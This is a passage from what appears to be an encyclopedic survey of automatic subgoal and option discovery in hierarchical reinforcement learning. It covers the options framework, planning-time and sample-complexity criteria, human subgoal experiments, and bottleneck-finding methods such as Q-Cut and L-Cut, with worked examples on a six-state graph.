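# Automatic subgoal and option discovery in hierarchical reinforcement learning

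## Options, subgoals and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning lets the agent make decisions at more than one time scale. A traveller, for example, decides whether to make a journey, then whether to fly or drive, and much later which muscles to move to pick up a suitcase. Similarly, a hierarchical agent picks an intermediate goal, such as reaching a door, and uses a routine to choose the individual steps that get it there.

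In several frameworks of the 1990s, a human designer supplied the subgoals by writing down a hierarchy of subtasks, and the agent learned how to carry out each one. Automatic subgoal discovery, or option discovery, aims to have the agent find the hierarchy itself. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), sorts the methods by whether they learn from the agent's own experience, recorded data, or large pretrained models.

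### The underlying decision problem

Nearly all of this work starts from the Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. These single-step actions are called primitive actions. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

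The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fifth step adds 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, to the return. The value of a state under a particular policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows that policy. An optimal policy has the highest achievable value in every state.

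The rewards in this sum make up the task reward. Formally, the environment delivers this reward, but the approach relies on the user to define a reward function that encourages the desired behaviour, as Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the paper that introduced options, uses a four-rooms grid that is now a standard test case. Each cell is a state, walls divide the grid into four rooms, and each room has two hallway cells leading out of it. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. The move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent slips in one of the other three directions, each with probability 1/9. If it would hit a wall, it stays put. Reaching the goal cell gives a reward of +1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9.

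### What an option is

An option is a course of action with three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s, and the termination condition β(s) gives the probability that the option stops there. If it does not stop, π chooses the next action.

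Luo's McGill University lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the triple with a squirrel storing food. The option can start when the squirrel has acorns in its cheek pouches, the policy is to carry them to a nest, and the option ends once they are there.

In the four-rooms grid, Sutton and colleagues wrote eight options by hand, two per room, each leading to one of the room's hallways. A hallway option can start anywhere in its room or in the room's other hallway. Its policy follows a shortest path to the target hallway while avoiding the other one. The option stops with probability 0 inside the room and 1 outside, so accidentally leaving through the wrong hallway also ends it.

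Primitive actions are also options under this definition. Each can start wherever the action is available, always selects that action, and always stops after one step. An agent can therefore choose from one set that contains both primitive actions and longer options. The definition can also be extended to options with time limits. Whether an option with a twenty-step limit stops depends on how many steps have passed since it started, as well as on the current state.

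Most discovery methods build each option around a subgoal, which is a state, a set of states or a direction of change that the option learns to bring about. The triple that defines an option doesn't require a subgoal, so an option could also act at random and stop at random.

### Choosing among options

The high-level policy chooses which option to run. In the simplest arrangement, called call-and-return, each option runs until it stops, and the policy then chooses another in the state the agent has reached. The number of steps each decision covers can vary, for example from one to thirty.

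When an agent's decisions vary in length, it faces a semi-Markov decision process rather than an ordinary Markov decision process, and each choice leads to a next state after a random amount of time. Sutton and colleagues showed that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of options that the agent runs to completion, forms a semi-Markov decision process. This is because the probabilities of where an option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect depend only on the option and the state in which it starts, not on earlier history.

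The result matters because existing learning algorithms carry over with small changes. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a running estimate Q(s, o) of the return from choosing option o in state s. After an option has run for k steps, collected discounted reward r and stopped in s′, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′, and α is a step size. The main difference from the one-step version is the factor γᵏ, which discounts future value according to how long the option took.

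The hallway options sped up planning in the 1999 four-rooms experiments. These experiments used value iteration, a planning method that sweeps over all the states and recomputes each value from the values of the states that can follow it. With primitive actions, accurate values spread outwards from the goal one cell per sweep. With the hallway options, they spread room by room, and when the goal was itself a hallway, two sweeps were enough to find an optimal policy.

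The paper acknowledges that this was a favourable case. When the goal was moved to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not solve the planning problem, because they all lead to hallways. Adding the primitive actions back fixed this. In the first two sweeps, values spread from the goal one cell at a time. They then reached a hallway, and by the fourth sweep they were close to correct everywhere.

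Adding options to primitive actions doesn't change the best achievable return, because primitive actions can already produce any behaviour an option can. If the agent can choose only from options, its return may be lower. Options also change which behaviours the agent tries early and often, and so which ones it is likely to learn. Always running options to the end can also lower the return. An agent that re-evaluates at each step can interrupt an option when switching looks better, but the semi-Markov description, which treats an option as an indivisible unit, then no longer fits the agent exactly.

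### Specifying an option and learning it

People who could see the floor plan designed the eight hallway options. In the last part of the 1999 paper, the agent learned the routes, but only after the experimenters had specified which hallway each option should reach. They gave the target hallway a subgoal value of 1 and every state outside the room a value of 0, let the agent move at random, and used Q-learning to work out the actions. Sutton and colleagues said that they were not addressing where subgoals come from.

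Discovery methods take up that question, and it helps to keep two steps apart. Specification settles what an option should achieve. Learning finds a policy that achieves it, along with suitable conditions for starting and stopping. Klissarov and colleagues build their general template around this division. The agent repeats a loop:

1. It interacts with the environment and stores the experience.
2. It specifies new objectives for its options, or refines old ones.
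3. It trains the options on those objectives.
4. It improves the high-level policy that chooses among them.

Their example is a robot learning to grasp. The specification step identifies grasping as a useful subgoal and defines a signal that is positive when the robot holds the object. In the learning step, the robot trains a policy to maximise that signal, and might learn to start the option when the object is nearby and stop it when the grip is secure. The robot then learns when grasping is worth doing by improving its high-level policy.

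The order and frequency of the steps vary considerably between methods. Some methods specify all their subgoals in a preliminary phase and never revise them, while others repeat the whole loop continually. Some give every option the same fixed objective, which leaves almost nothing to specify. Discovery sometimes takes more experience and computation than solving the task directly.

The signal in the grasping example is an option reward, an internal reward that trains one option towards its subgoal. It differs from the task reward, which the whole agent is meant to maximise. The same subgoal can have different option rewards. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows why this matters with a grid of two rooms and one hallway. The start is in one room and the goal, worth +1, is in the other. The agent receives a reward of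 −1 for each step in a field of cells between the start and the hallway.

If the subgoal is the hallway and the option reward is −1 for every step until arrival, the option learns the shortest path, which runs straight through the costly field. If the option reward is instead the task reward plus a bonus for stopping in the hallway, the option learns to go down and around the field. Both options have the same subgoal, but only the second is likely to be part of a good solution to the whole task.

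The same paper offers a compact way to write down such specifications. Let c(s) be a signal the option collects on entering each state, and z(s) a final payment for the state in which it stops. An option that runs for K steps then tries to maximise the expected value of

c(S₁) + γc(S₂) + … + γᴷ⁻¹c(S_K) + γᴷ⁻¹z(S_K)

Specifying an option means choosing c and z, which together make up the option reward. The policy and the stopping rule are then learned. For the shortest-path option, c is −1 everywhere, while z is 0 at the subgoal and minus infinity elsewhere, so stopping early is never worthwhile. Many discovery methods differ only in their choice of c and z, but Klissarov and colleagues also include methods that derive options from demonstrations or program code, with no reward to maximise.

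Even with a given option reward, there are a great many possible triples, so most methods narrow the search by fixing part of the triple in advance. A common choice is to let every option start in any state. Another is to stop each option after at most H steps, or with probability 1/H at every step, which gives an average duration of H steps without tracking elapsed time.

### One policy for many goals

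Training a separate policy for each subgoal becomes wasteful when there are thousands of them. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an extra input, so one network can learn to reach many goals and may generalise to goals it was not trained on. In the basic version, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches g and 0 otherwise. A denser reward can instead measure how similar the current state is to the goal.

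Murphy treats this as a special case of options. Each goal names one option, which can start in any state and stops when the state is similar enough to the goal. Many options can be described by a goal in this way, but not all, since some useful skills, such as Murphy's example of driving in a circle, have no end state to aim for.

The goal space is the set of possible goals. It can be the set of all states, but it is often smaller. For example, a function φ(s) might reduce a robot's full state to the position of its hand, so that goals are hand positions. The designer can specify φ, or the agent can learn it as a representation. Each goal also needs a test of success, so *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a representation of the goal paired with a function that measures progress towards it.

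### Where the designer's wishes enter

"Autotelic" agents (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generate their own goals. In classical reinforcement learning, the reward function is part of the environment. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes an autotelic agent as having its own reward function for goals and a rule for sampling those goals from a goal space. A designer can still influence such systems through the task reward, the rule that picks subgoals, and the goal space.

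In four rooms, the task reward fixes the destination and leaves the route to the agent. Designers sometimes try to help by also rewarding intermediate achievements, but this can backfire. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. An option reward for touching the ball carries less of this risk, provided that the high-level policy still learns from the original task reward and has something better to choose. However, the task reward may not determine the subgoals, since quite different sets of options can earn the same return.

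The rule for choosing subgoals affects where an agent goes, even in an environment with no task reward. For example, the same agent will go to different places depending on whether the rule selects states that connect separate regions or states the agent has rarely visited. The rule usually reflects its designer's view of what makes a subgoal useful, and that view shapes the agent's behaviour whether or not it suits the task.

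The goal space is easier to overlook, but it limits which subgoals a method can select. If goals are positions on a map, no selection rule can pick "be holding the key", because a position doesn't record whether the agent has the key. Learning the goal space loosens this restriction, but the designer still shapes the space through the data and objective used to train the representation. In the 1999 four-rooms experiments, people made all three choices by hand. Discovery methods mostly automate the choice of subgoals, and some also automate part of the goal space.

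### The six-state example

Four rooms is too large to work through with pencil and paper. A graph of six states keeps the feature that matters most, two well-connected regions with a narrow passage between them:

```
A             E
| \         / |
|  C ----- D  |
| /         \ |
B             F
```

This is a state graph, with a node for each state and an edge wherever one action can lead from one state to another. A, B and C form the left-hand room and are all joined to one another. D, E and F form the right-hand room in the same way. The edge C–D is the doorway, the only connection between the rooms.

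The primitive actions in each state are moves along its edges. The agent can cross every edge in both directions and every move succeeds, so it has two actions in A and three in C. One possible option starts in A or B, moves to C and stops there. The example has no task reward. An agent that starts in A would need the doorway to reach a reward at F, but not one at B.

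## Deciding what subgoals are for

A subgoal's usefulness depends on the tasks the agent will face, as the doorway in the six-state example showed, and on what the subgoal is supposed to improve.

Klissarov and colleagues describe several benefits of options. Options can improve exploration, because an agent that commits to a course of action for twenty steps usually gets further than one that picks a random action at each step. They can also help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions led to a reward, because there are fewer decisions to sort through when each one covers many steps. Options learned on one task can transfer to another. Finally, options can reduce the computation needed for planning, in which an agent uses a model of the environment to predict what would happen instead of trying it. A model of a whole option covers many steps at once, so the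 agent makes fewer predictions and errors have fewer chances to build up.

Exploration and planning call for different subgoals. An agent exploring an unfamiliar building needs options that lead to places it has rarely seen. An agent planning a route to a known exit does best with options that end at the exit, but these become much less useful if the exit moves.

Most discovery methods start from a hunch that certain subgoals, such as doorways, are useful, and experiments then test whether they help. A smaller number of methods define the quantity to improve and search for the options that improve it most.

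### Planning a single task in fewer sweeps

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, measure planning time in sweeps of value iteration. Let L(O) be the number of sweeps an agent with its primitive actions and the options in O needs before every state's value is within a small error ε of the optimal value. They pose two problems:

- minimise L(O) subject to |O| ≤ k
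- minimise |O| subject to L(O) ≤ ℓ

One problem is to find at most k options that make planning as fast as possible, and the other is to find the fewest options that reduce planning to ℓ sweeps.

If any option is allowed, a single option that starts anywhere and follows the optimal policy to the goal solves both problems. This answer is useless because finding that option means solving the task. The paper therefore concentrates on point options, each of which has exactly one starting state and one stopping state.

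In the six-state example, let reaching F earn a reward of 1 and end the task. Without options, the values of D and E are correct after one sweep, C after two, and A and B after three. Under this criterion, the best single point option runs from C to F. With it, the value of C is correct after one sweep and the values of A and B after two, and no other single point option does as well. If the reward moves to B, the best option runs from D to B. The task reward therefore determines where the option ends, while its starting point depends on the layout of the rooms.

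Both problems are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof shows that an algorithm for choosing options could also solve set cover, which was already known to be NP-hard. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection together contain every element. For example, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} together cover the numbers 1 to 5.

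Jinnai and colleagues build an environment with a state for each element, a state for each set, a copy of each set's state, and a goal. From an element, the agent can move to any set that contains it, then to that set's copy, then to the goal. The elements are three moves from the goal, so two sweeps are not enough. An option from a set's state straight to the goal puts every element in that set two moves from the goal. Finding k options that allow planning to finish in two sweeps is therefore the same as finding k sets that cover all the elements.

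Even approximating the smallest set of options is hard. If actions have certain outcomes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set smaller than roughly log n times the minimum size, where n is the size of the problem, unless P = NP. The paper gives an algorithm that roughly matches this limit. If outcomes are random, the best factor that can be guaranteed is only slightly below n, under a somewhat stronger assumption, and returning every candidate option achieves a factor of n. The problems also stay NP-hard when the agent faces a distribution of tasks instead of one.

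The approximation algorithms take longer to run than solving the task itself. Jinnai and colleagues offer them as a benchmark for faster methods. On an 11 × 11 four-rooms grid, they found the best sets of up to four point options by trying every combination. These options started close to the doorways. Options that started at states lying on many shortest paths did almost as well, especially when there were only a few of them. This supports the hunch about doorways, but only for one goal in a small grid, and they did not count the time needed to compute a model for each option.

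The criterion has other limits. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* counts sweeps of one planning algorithm, and *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) acknowledges that this count captures only part of what it means to speed up planning. *Toward Discovering Options That Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) objects to the restriction to point options. That restriction changes what counts as a small set, because a hallway option from the 1999 experiments can start anywhere in its room and so would count as one point option per starting cell.

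### Planning for many destinations

An agent that has to reach many different places needs options that aren't tied to one goal. Ivanov, Bagaria and Konidaris (2025), in *Discovering Options That Minimize Average Planning Time*, treat each option as a new edge in the state graph, which the agent can follow in both directions. They look for the k options that minimise the average distance between states:

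AvgDist = (1/|S|²) Σ d(s, s′)

The sum is over all pairs of a start state s and a goal state s′, |S| is the number of states, and d(s, s′) is the fewest edges needed to get from s to s′ after adding the options. An option counts as one edge however many actions it takes, because value iteration can pass a value across it in one sweep.

In the six-state example, the average distance without options is 54/36, or 1.5. An option between C and F lowers it to 48/36, while an option between A and E lowers it to 46/36. So a second link between the far corners is better by this criterion than an option that starts at the doorway. No single goal determines where the options end. The designer influences this by choosing how much weight each journey gets, and by default all journeys are weighted equally.

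Counting every option as one edge ignores how many actions the option takes. With the new link, the route from B to A to E has two edges but takes four actions, while the route through the doorway takes three. Value iteration finds a route from B to E in two sweeps, but when later rewards count for less, it needs a third sweep to find the best one. A low average distance therefore means that the agent finds a plan quickly, but not always the shortest plan.

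To choose the options, Ivanov and colleagues adapt a problem in which a company wants to serve a set of cities from a few warehouses at low cost, and pays a penalty for any city it leaves out. Here, the warehouses are the end points of options, and the penalty is roughly how long a journey takes with primitive actions alone. The algorithm picks k + 1 states and links one of them to each of the others, so the agent can get between any two of the chosen states with at most two options.

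This problem is also NP-hard, so the algorithm uses an approximate solver that finds a solution with an objective value at most α times the minimum. The algorithm can use nearly twice as many as k options, and the resulting average distance is guaranteed to be at most 4α times the best achievable with k. The solver in the theoretical analysis has an α below 2, but the experiments used a faster one with an α of 5, so the guaranteed factor there is 20.

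The sum of all the distances also bounds planning time only loosely. Ivanov and colleagues prove that the total number of sweeps over all goals is at most this sum. In the six-state example without options, the total is 16 sweeps and the limit is 54. The method may do much better in practice than its guarantees suggest. On four discrete and two continuous control problems, it outperformed eigenoptions and covering options, which are designed to shorten the time a random walk takes to reach distant states.

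### Learning later tasks with less experience

An agent without a model has to learn from its own experience, and then the number of steps it takes in the environment matters more than the number of sweeps. Brunskill and Li (2014), in *PAC-Inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that faces a series of tasks over its lifetime. Their measure is sample complexity, which is roughly the amount of experience the agent needs before it behaves almost optimally. If N(M, O) is the sample complexity of task M with options O, the aim is to choose O to minimise

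N(M₁, O) + N(M₂, O) + … + N(M_T, O)

over T tasks. Brunskill and Li gave the first formal analysis of the sample complexity of learning with options, and used it to design a discovery algorithm. According to Ivanov and colleagues, they also found the discovery problem to be NP-hard, and their approximation algorithm has no guarantee of coming close to the best set.

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, start from a set of tasks with known solutions. They ask which options would make those solutions easiest to find by trial and error. Their score is the model evidence, a measure from Bayesian statistics of how well a model accounts for data. Here each model is a set of options and the data are the solutions. If every policy is equally likely beforehand, the score is a simple proportion:

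P(solutions | options) = (policies that produce the solutions) / (all policies available with those options)

The trip from A to F in the six-state example shows how the score works. Without options, the agent must pick the right one of two choices at A, three at C and three at D, so one policy in 18 succeeds. Adding an option for leaving each room gives the agent three choices at A and four at D. The option's own policy must also be right at A and C, so the proportion falls to one in 72. On a later trip from A to E, the option's policy is already settled, so only the agent's choices at A and D remain. The proportion is then one in 12, compared with one in 18 without options.

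The options help when they are reused across trips, but they add a wrong choice to every trip that doesn't need them. From A to B, for example, the chance of choosing correctly falls from one in two to one in three. Over all thirty possible trips in the six-state example, the two options score worse than no options because the rooms are so small. In the larger grid that Solway and colleagues studied, the split at the doorways scored highest.

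They proved that the options with the highest evidence also minimise the geometric mean number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution, and that they give the shortest description of the solutions. They considered only options for moving between regions of the graph, and searched for the best division into regions with a genetic algorithm, which may not find it. The calculation also requires the solutions in advance, so it is more a standard for judging options than a procedure an agent could follow.

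### Which subgoals people choose

Solway and colleagues then tested whether people divide up environments in the way their criterion recommends. Forty participants learned the layout of a town with ten locations by practising which places were next to each other, without seeing a map. Every location had three neighbours, so none stood out, but the town consisted of two clusters joined by a single link. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After adjusting for chance, the two locations at the ends of the link were their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others.

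Asking about a bus stop may have prompted people to look for a central place, so two further experiments left out the bus stop. When ten participants were asked for a location on the shortest route between two places in a different town, they tended to name the bottleneck. A group of 21 was quicker to judge whether a location lay on the shortest route when it was at the boundary between regions. In a fourth experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, and the criterion predicted that people would prefer the one that crossed fewer boundaries between regions. Seventeen participants took that solution more often, and seven took the other more often.

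The navigation graphs had obvious bottlenecks, so they can't tell us much about why people chose them. In the six-state example, for instance, C and D have the most neighbours and also lie on the most shortest paths. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, used more varied graphs to separate such explanations. Their own theory is that people pick a set of subgoals Z to maximise

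V(Z) = Σ p(s₀, g) V_Z(s₀, g)

where p(s₀, g) is the probability of having to travel from s₀ to g. V_Z(s₀, g) is the best value of minus the path length minus the planning time, when the planner may go through subgoals in Z.

Under this theory, the best subgoals depend on how the planner searches. Placing a subgoal halfway along a route speeds up breadth-first search, which checks all the nearest states before moving outwards, but slows down a random walk, which would often reach the goal without passing through the subgoal. Correa and colleagues compared the theories on all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes. For a random walk, the best subgoals were mostly states with many neighbours. For iterative deepening, which repeats a search with a larger depth limit each time, they were mostly states on many shortest paths (high betweenness centrality).

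The experiment used 30 of these graphs, and the analysis included 806 people. After practising trips between locations, the participants said where they would go along the way, which location they would set as a subgoal, and where they would want to teleport. Betweenness predicted their answers best. Among the theories based on an explicit criterion, the planning-cost theory with iterative deepening did best, ahead of Solway and colleagues' model. Short extra trips during practice made it possible to rule out the simpler explanation that people named the places they had visited most. However, the instructions suggested that setting subgoals might help, and the main results rely on participants' own reports of their subgoals.

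Betweenness depends only on the layout of the graph, but people's experience matters too. In the first experiment in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020), 87 people learned a ring of ten subway stations with no bottleneck. They practised trips from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, along with random ones. They then had to travel from 6 to 1, which takes five steps in either direction. Fifty-eight of them set off towards station 5. The theory had predicted this, because that route passes through only two of the three practised groups of stations.

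This habit could also lead people to choose a longer route. In a second experiment, the researchers removed station 10, which made the other direction shorter, but 53 of 78 people with the same kind of training still set off the long way round. When the whole map was visible, 52 of 119 did so, compared with 21 of 90 in a control group that had practised only random trips.

Tomov and colleagues argue that Solway's model can't explain these results because it assumes a fixed set of tasks. The version Solway and colleagues applied does count every trip equally, but their criterion can be applied to any set of tasks. The effect of rewards is harder to explain. In another ring, neighbouring stations were grouped by how many points they gave. Only the points at the destination counted on the test trip, so the groups were no help in planning it, yet a modest majority (102 of 174 people) chose the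 route that crossed fewer boundaries between groups. Tomov and colleagues suggest that people treat places with similar rewards as belonging together, whether or not this saves them effort.

### When discovery repays its cost

An agent with the wrong options can learn more slowly than one with none. In simulations by Solway and colleagues, an agent with options for reaching doorways learned much faster than an agent without options, while one with options for reaching the corners of rooms learned much more slowly. According to Jinnai and colleagues, *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) had already pointed out that adding options can worsen learning, and argued that options can help by encouraging the agent either to explore or to exploit what it already knows. Klissarov and colleagues cite the same paper for cases in which badly matched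 options led to very poor exploration.

In the six-state example, an agent at A that chooses at random has a one in two chance of moving to B. Adding an option that runs to D lowers that chance to one in three, and choosing the option leaves the agent two moves from B. Even doorway options, which do well on the planning criteria, can hinder exploration in this way.

Good options have a price as well, which can exceed the cost of solving the task directly. Suppose that discovery takes C steps of experience, and that a later task takes F steps without options and H steps with them. Discovery pays for itself after n tasks if

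n(F − H) > C

If discovery takes 10,000 steps and the options cut each later task from 3,000 steps to 1,000, the agent makes up the discovery steps after five tasks. It never makes them up if the options don't speed up later tasks. If there is only one task, discovery has to take fewer steps than the options save on it.

Klissarov and colleagues suggest two main ways to make up for the computation and experience spent on discovering options. The agent can reuse its options across many tasks, or the designer can reduce the amount needed at the outset by using recorded data or pretrained models. Computation and experience may also differ greatly in how hard they are to obtain. A robot that wears out its joints with every trial might benefit from hours of extra computation that save it a few hundred attempts, while an agent in a fast simulator might not.

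The agent may also have to accept a lower return in exchange for faster learning. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which spares the agent from learning the individual movements but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

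## Finding bottleneck states

Subgoal discovery is more likely to be worthwhile if the agent can find good subgoals using few resources, and one family of methods tries to do this by finding bottleneck states. A bottleneck state is one that many routes between well-connected regions must pass through. The usual example is a doorway, but a bottleneck doesn't have to be a place. Picking up a key is also a bottleneck in a video game where the key opens the way to further levels.

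Klissarov and colleagues set out a general procedure that most of these methods follow:

1. The agent collects trajectories, which are records of the states it visited in order.
2. It gives each state a score, often after turning the trajectories into a state graph.
3. It keeps the high-scoring states as subgoals.
4. It trains an option to reach each subgoal.

In the simplest version, the option can start in any state, stops at the bottleneck, and earns a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The agent can often train the option on stored experience, without taking extra steps in the environment. The methods differ mainly in how they score states, and only some of the scores depend on the task reward.

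### Comparing successes with failures

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, look for states that the agent visits when it succeeds but not when it fails. Their method first sorts the trajectories into those that reached the goal and those that did not. As Klissarov and colleagues restate it, the diverse density of a state s is

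DD(s) = Π P(s ∈ τ) × Π (1 − P(s ∈ τ))

The first product is over the successful trajectories τ, and the second is over the unsuccessful ones. P(s ∈ τ) is the number of times s appears in τ divided by the length of τ. States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

In the six-state example, suppose the reward is at F and the agent succeeds with the trajectories A→C→D→F and B→C→D→E→F but fails with A→B→C→A→B. D scores 1/4 × 1/5 × 1 = 0.05. C scores 0.04 because the failed trajectory also visits it. A, B and E score 0 because each appears in only one successful trajectory. F scores 0.05, the same as D, because every successful trajectory ends there. The agent therefore needs another rule to exclude the goal.

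The scores depend heavily on the task reward, because it determines which trajectories count as successes. If the reward moves to B, an agent that starts at A can succeed by going straight to B, and a single such success gives both C and D a score of 0.

The method also can't start until the agent has reached the goal, usually several times. By then the agent has done some of the exploration that the options were meant to make easier. Klissarov and colleagues describe a variant by Stolle and Precup (2002) that looks for states the agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. This variant doesn't need labeled successes and failures, and it can find bottlenecks that aren't on the way to one particular goal. However, Şimşek and Barto (2008) object in *Skill characterization based on betweenness* that the agent must already know the optimal policy for every task.

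### Cutting the state graph in two

An agent can look for narrow passages in the state graph before it has solved a task. *Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) does this with a minimum cut. Each edge has a capacity, which limits how much can flow along it. The minimum cut between a source state and a target state is the set of edges with the smallest total capacity whose removal leaves no route from the source to the target. Standard algorithms can find it by computing the maximum flow between the two states.

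Q-Cut works as follows:

1. The agent builds a graph of the states it has visited and the moves it has observed.
2. It sets the capacity of the move from i to j to n(i → j)/n(i), the fraction of visits to i that led straight to j.
3. It picks a source and a target and finds the minimum cut, which divides the states into a source side N₁ and a target side N₂.
4. It keeps the cut if |N₁| × |N₂| / (number of edges cut) is above a threshold.
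5. It makes the state on the target side of each cut edge a subgoal, and trains an option to reach it from anywhere on the source side.

The capacities are a compromise between using raw counts and giving every move the same capacity. Raw counts would make the often-visited area near the start look wide and rarely visited areas look narrow, while equal capacities would ignore how often the agent makes each move.

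If A is the source and F is the target in the six-state example, and the agent moves at random, the move from C to D has a capacity of 1/3. Every other way of separating A from F has a capacity of at least 2/3, so the minimum cut is the edge C–D, and D becomes the subgoal. This cut has a quality of 3 × 3 / 1 = 9, compared with 1 × 5 / 2 = 2.5 for cutting off A alone.

The calculation doesn't use the task reward, but the choice of source and target can depend on it. In their first experiments, Menache and colleagues used the goal as the target and a random state in the starting room as the source. If B is the target in the six-state example, the minimum cut isolates B, with a quality of 2.5, and doesn't identify the doorway.

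These experiments used two mazes, each with two rooms. The rooms were joined by one passage in the first maze and by two in the second. The agent started each episode in the left-hand room, moved in its chosen direction 90% of the time, and received a reward of 1 at a goal in the right-hand room. It looked for a cut every 1,000 steps. Averaged over 50 runs, it did noticeably better than ordinary Q-learning within two or three episodes and came close to the best possible performance within 20 to 30. Menache and colleagues report that diverse density had needed about 25 episodes to produce a significant improvement in the one-passage maze.

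A single cut of the whole graph may miss most of the doorways in a building with many rooms. A second version, Segmented Q-Cut, divides the graph at each bottleneck it finds and then searches the parts separately. In a six-room maze, the agent found its first bottleneck about halfway through the first episode, on average, which gave it a useful subgoal before it had found the goal. It found two more bottlenecks by the middle of the second episode.

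### Using only recent experience

Some useful subgoals don't lie on any good cut of the whole graph. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2005) gives the example of a grid with a shortcut between two distant squares. The two ends of the shortcut are good subgoals, but any cut that crosses it must also cross many ordinary edges. The states in a short trajectory that uses the shortcut, however, form two clumps with a single edge between them.

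Their method, L-Cut, therefore builds a small graph from the agent's last few hundred steps, cuts it, and starts again with new experience. It looks for the division into blocks X and Y that minimises the normalised cut:

NCut(X, Y) = cut(X, Y)/vol(X) + cut(Y, X)/vol(Y)

Here cut(X, Y) is the number of observed moves from X to Y, and vol(X) is the number of moves that start in X. Each fraction estimates the probability that an agent in one block will move to the other on its next step. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so L-Cut approximates it using an eigenvector of a matrix that describes the graph.

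If the agent has crossed every edge of the six-state example once in each direction, seven moves start in each room and one of them leaves it. Dividing the graph at the doorway gives 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, while cutting off A gives 2/2 + 2/12, or about 1.17. The doorway is clearly the best place to cut, but Şimşek and colleagues would have rejected it in their main experiments, where they accepted only cuts below 0.05. Its value is above that threshold because the rooms are so small that leaving one is not rare.

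A short trajectory can appear to have a narrow passage even in an open square room. L-Cut therefore combines results from many graphs. In the experiments, a state became a subgoal only if it had appeared in more than ten graphs and was at the end of a cut edge in over a quarter of them.

An earlier method looks for the same kind of state without building a graph at all. Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, define the novelty of a state as 1/√n, where n is the number of visits since the counts were last reset. For a group of states, n is the average number of visits. The relative novelty of a state is then

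(novelty of the state and those just after it) / (novelty of the states just before it)

Suppose the agent has visited A, B and C nine times each and then crosses to D, E and F for the first time. If the score compares three states on each side, D scores 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3. C scores only about 1.6, because C is one of the three states in the numerator and has already been visited nine times.

A high score on one visit may be luck, so the method depends on how often a state scores highly. In random walks around a two-room grid, the doorway scored above 2 on about 7% of visits, and other states on about 0.6%. Şimşek and Barto used these figures to set a threshold, so that a state with 100 scores needs at least seven above 2 to count as a subgoal. They made the rule strict by treating a false alarm as 100 times as bad as a missed subgoal, because an arbitrary subgoal keeps drawing the agent to a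 useless place until the agent learns to ignore it.

Their agent identified the doorway of that grid as a subgoal in 25 of 30 runs, and within ten episodes it was reaching the goal in markedly fewer steps than ordinary Q-learning. This was an easy test, since the threshold came from the same grid. In the six-room maze from the Q-Cut experiments, the agent found 15.3 subgoals per run on average. Only 30% of these were doorways and another 24% were one step from a doorway, but the agent still learned much faster with the subgoals than without them.

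L-Cut was more selective in the two-room grid. It found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials, the doorway in 34 and a state next to it in the other 16. An agent with a similar number of randomly chosen subgoals did not learn efficiently, so merely having options doesn't explain the improvement.

The taxi problem, another standard test, shows that a bottleneck in the state graph can differ from one on a map. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to collect and deliver a passenger. L-Cut found an average of 12.23 subgoals per trial. Of these, 93.2% involved reaching the passenger or picking them up, and only 4.3% were at the two squares where walls force the taxi through a gap.

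Neither L-Cut nor relative novelty uses the task reward to score states, so the agent can find subgoals before it first reaches the goal and keep them if the goal moves. The reward may still affect the subgoals indirectly, because it changes the agent's policy and therefore the trajectories it collects. L-Cut needed a tiny penalty for each step to work well. Without it, the agent had little reason early on to prefer a single action to an option that took much longer.

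### Counting shortest paths

In their 2008 paper, Şimşek and Barto argue that a doorway is useful because it lies on the way between many pairs of states, and that separating two regions is only a side effect. They measure this with betweenness:

b(v) = Σ w(s, t) × σ(s, t, v)/σ(s, t)

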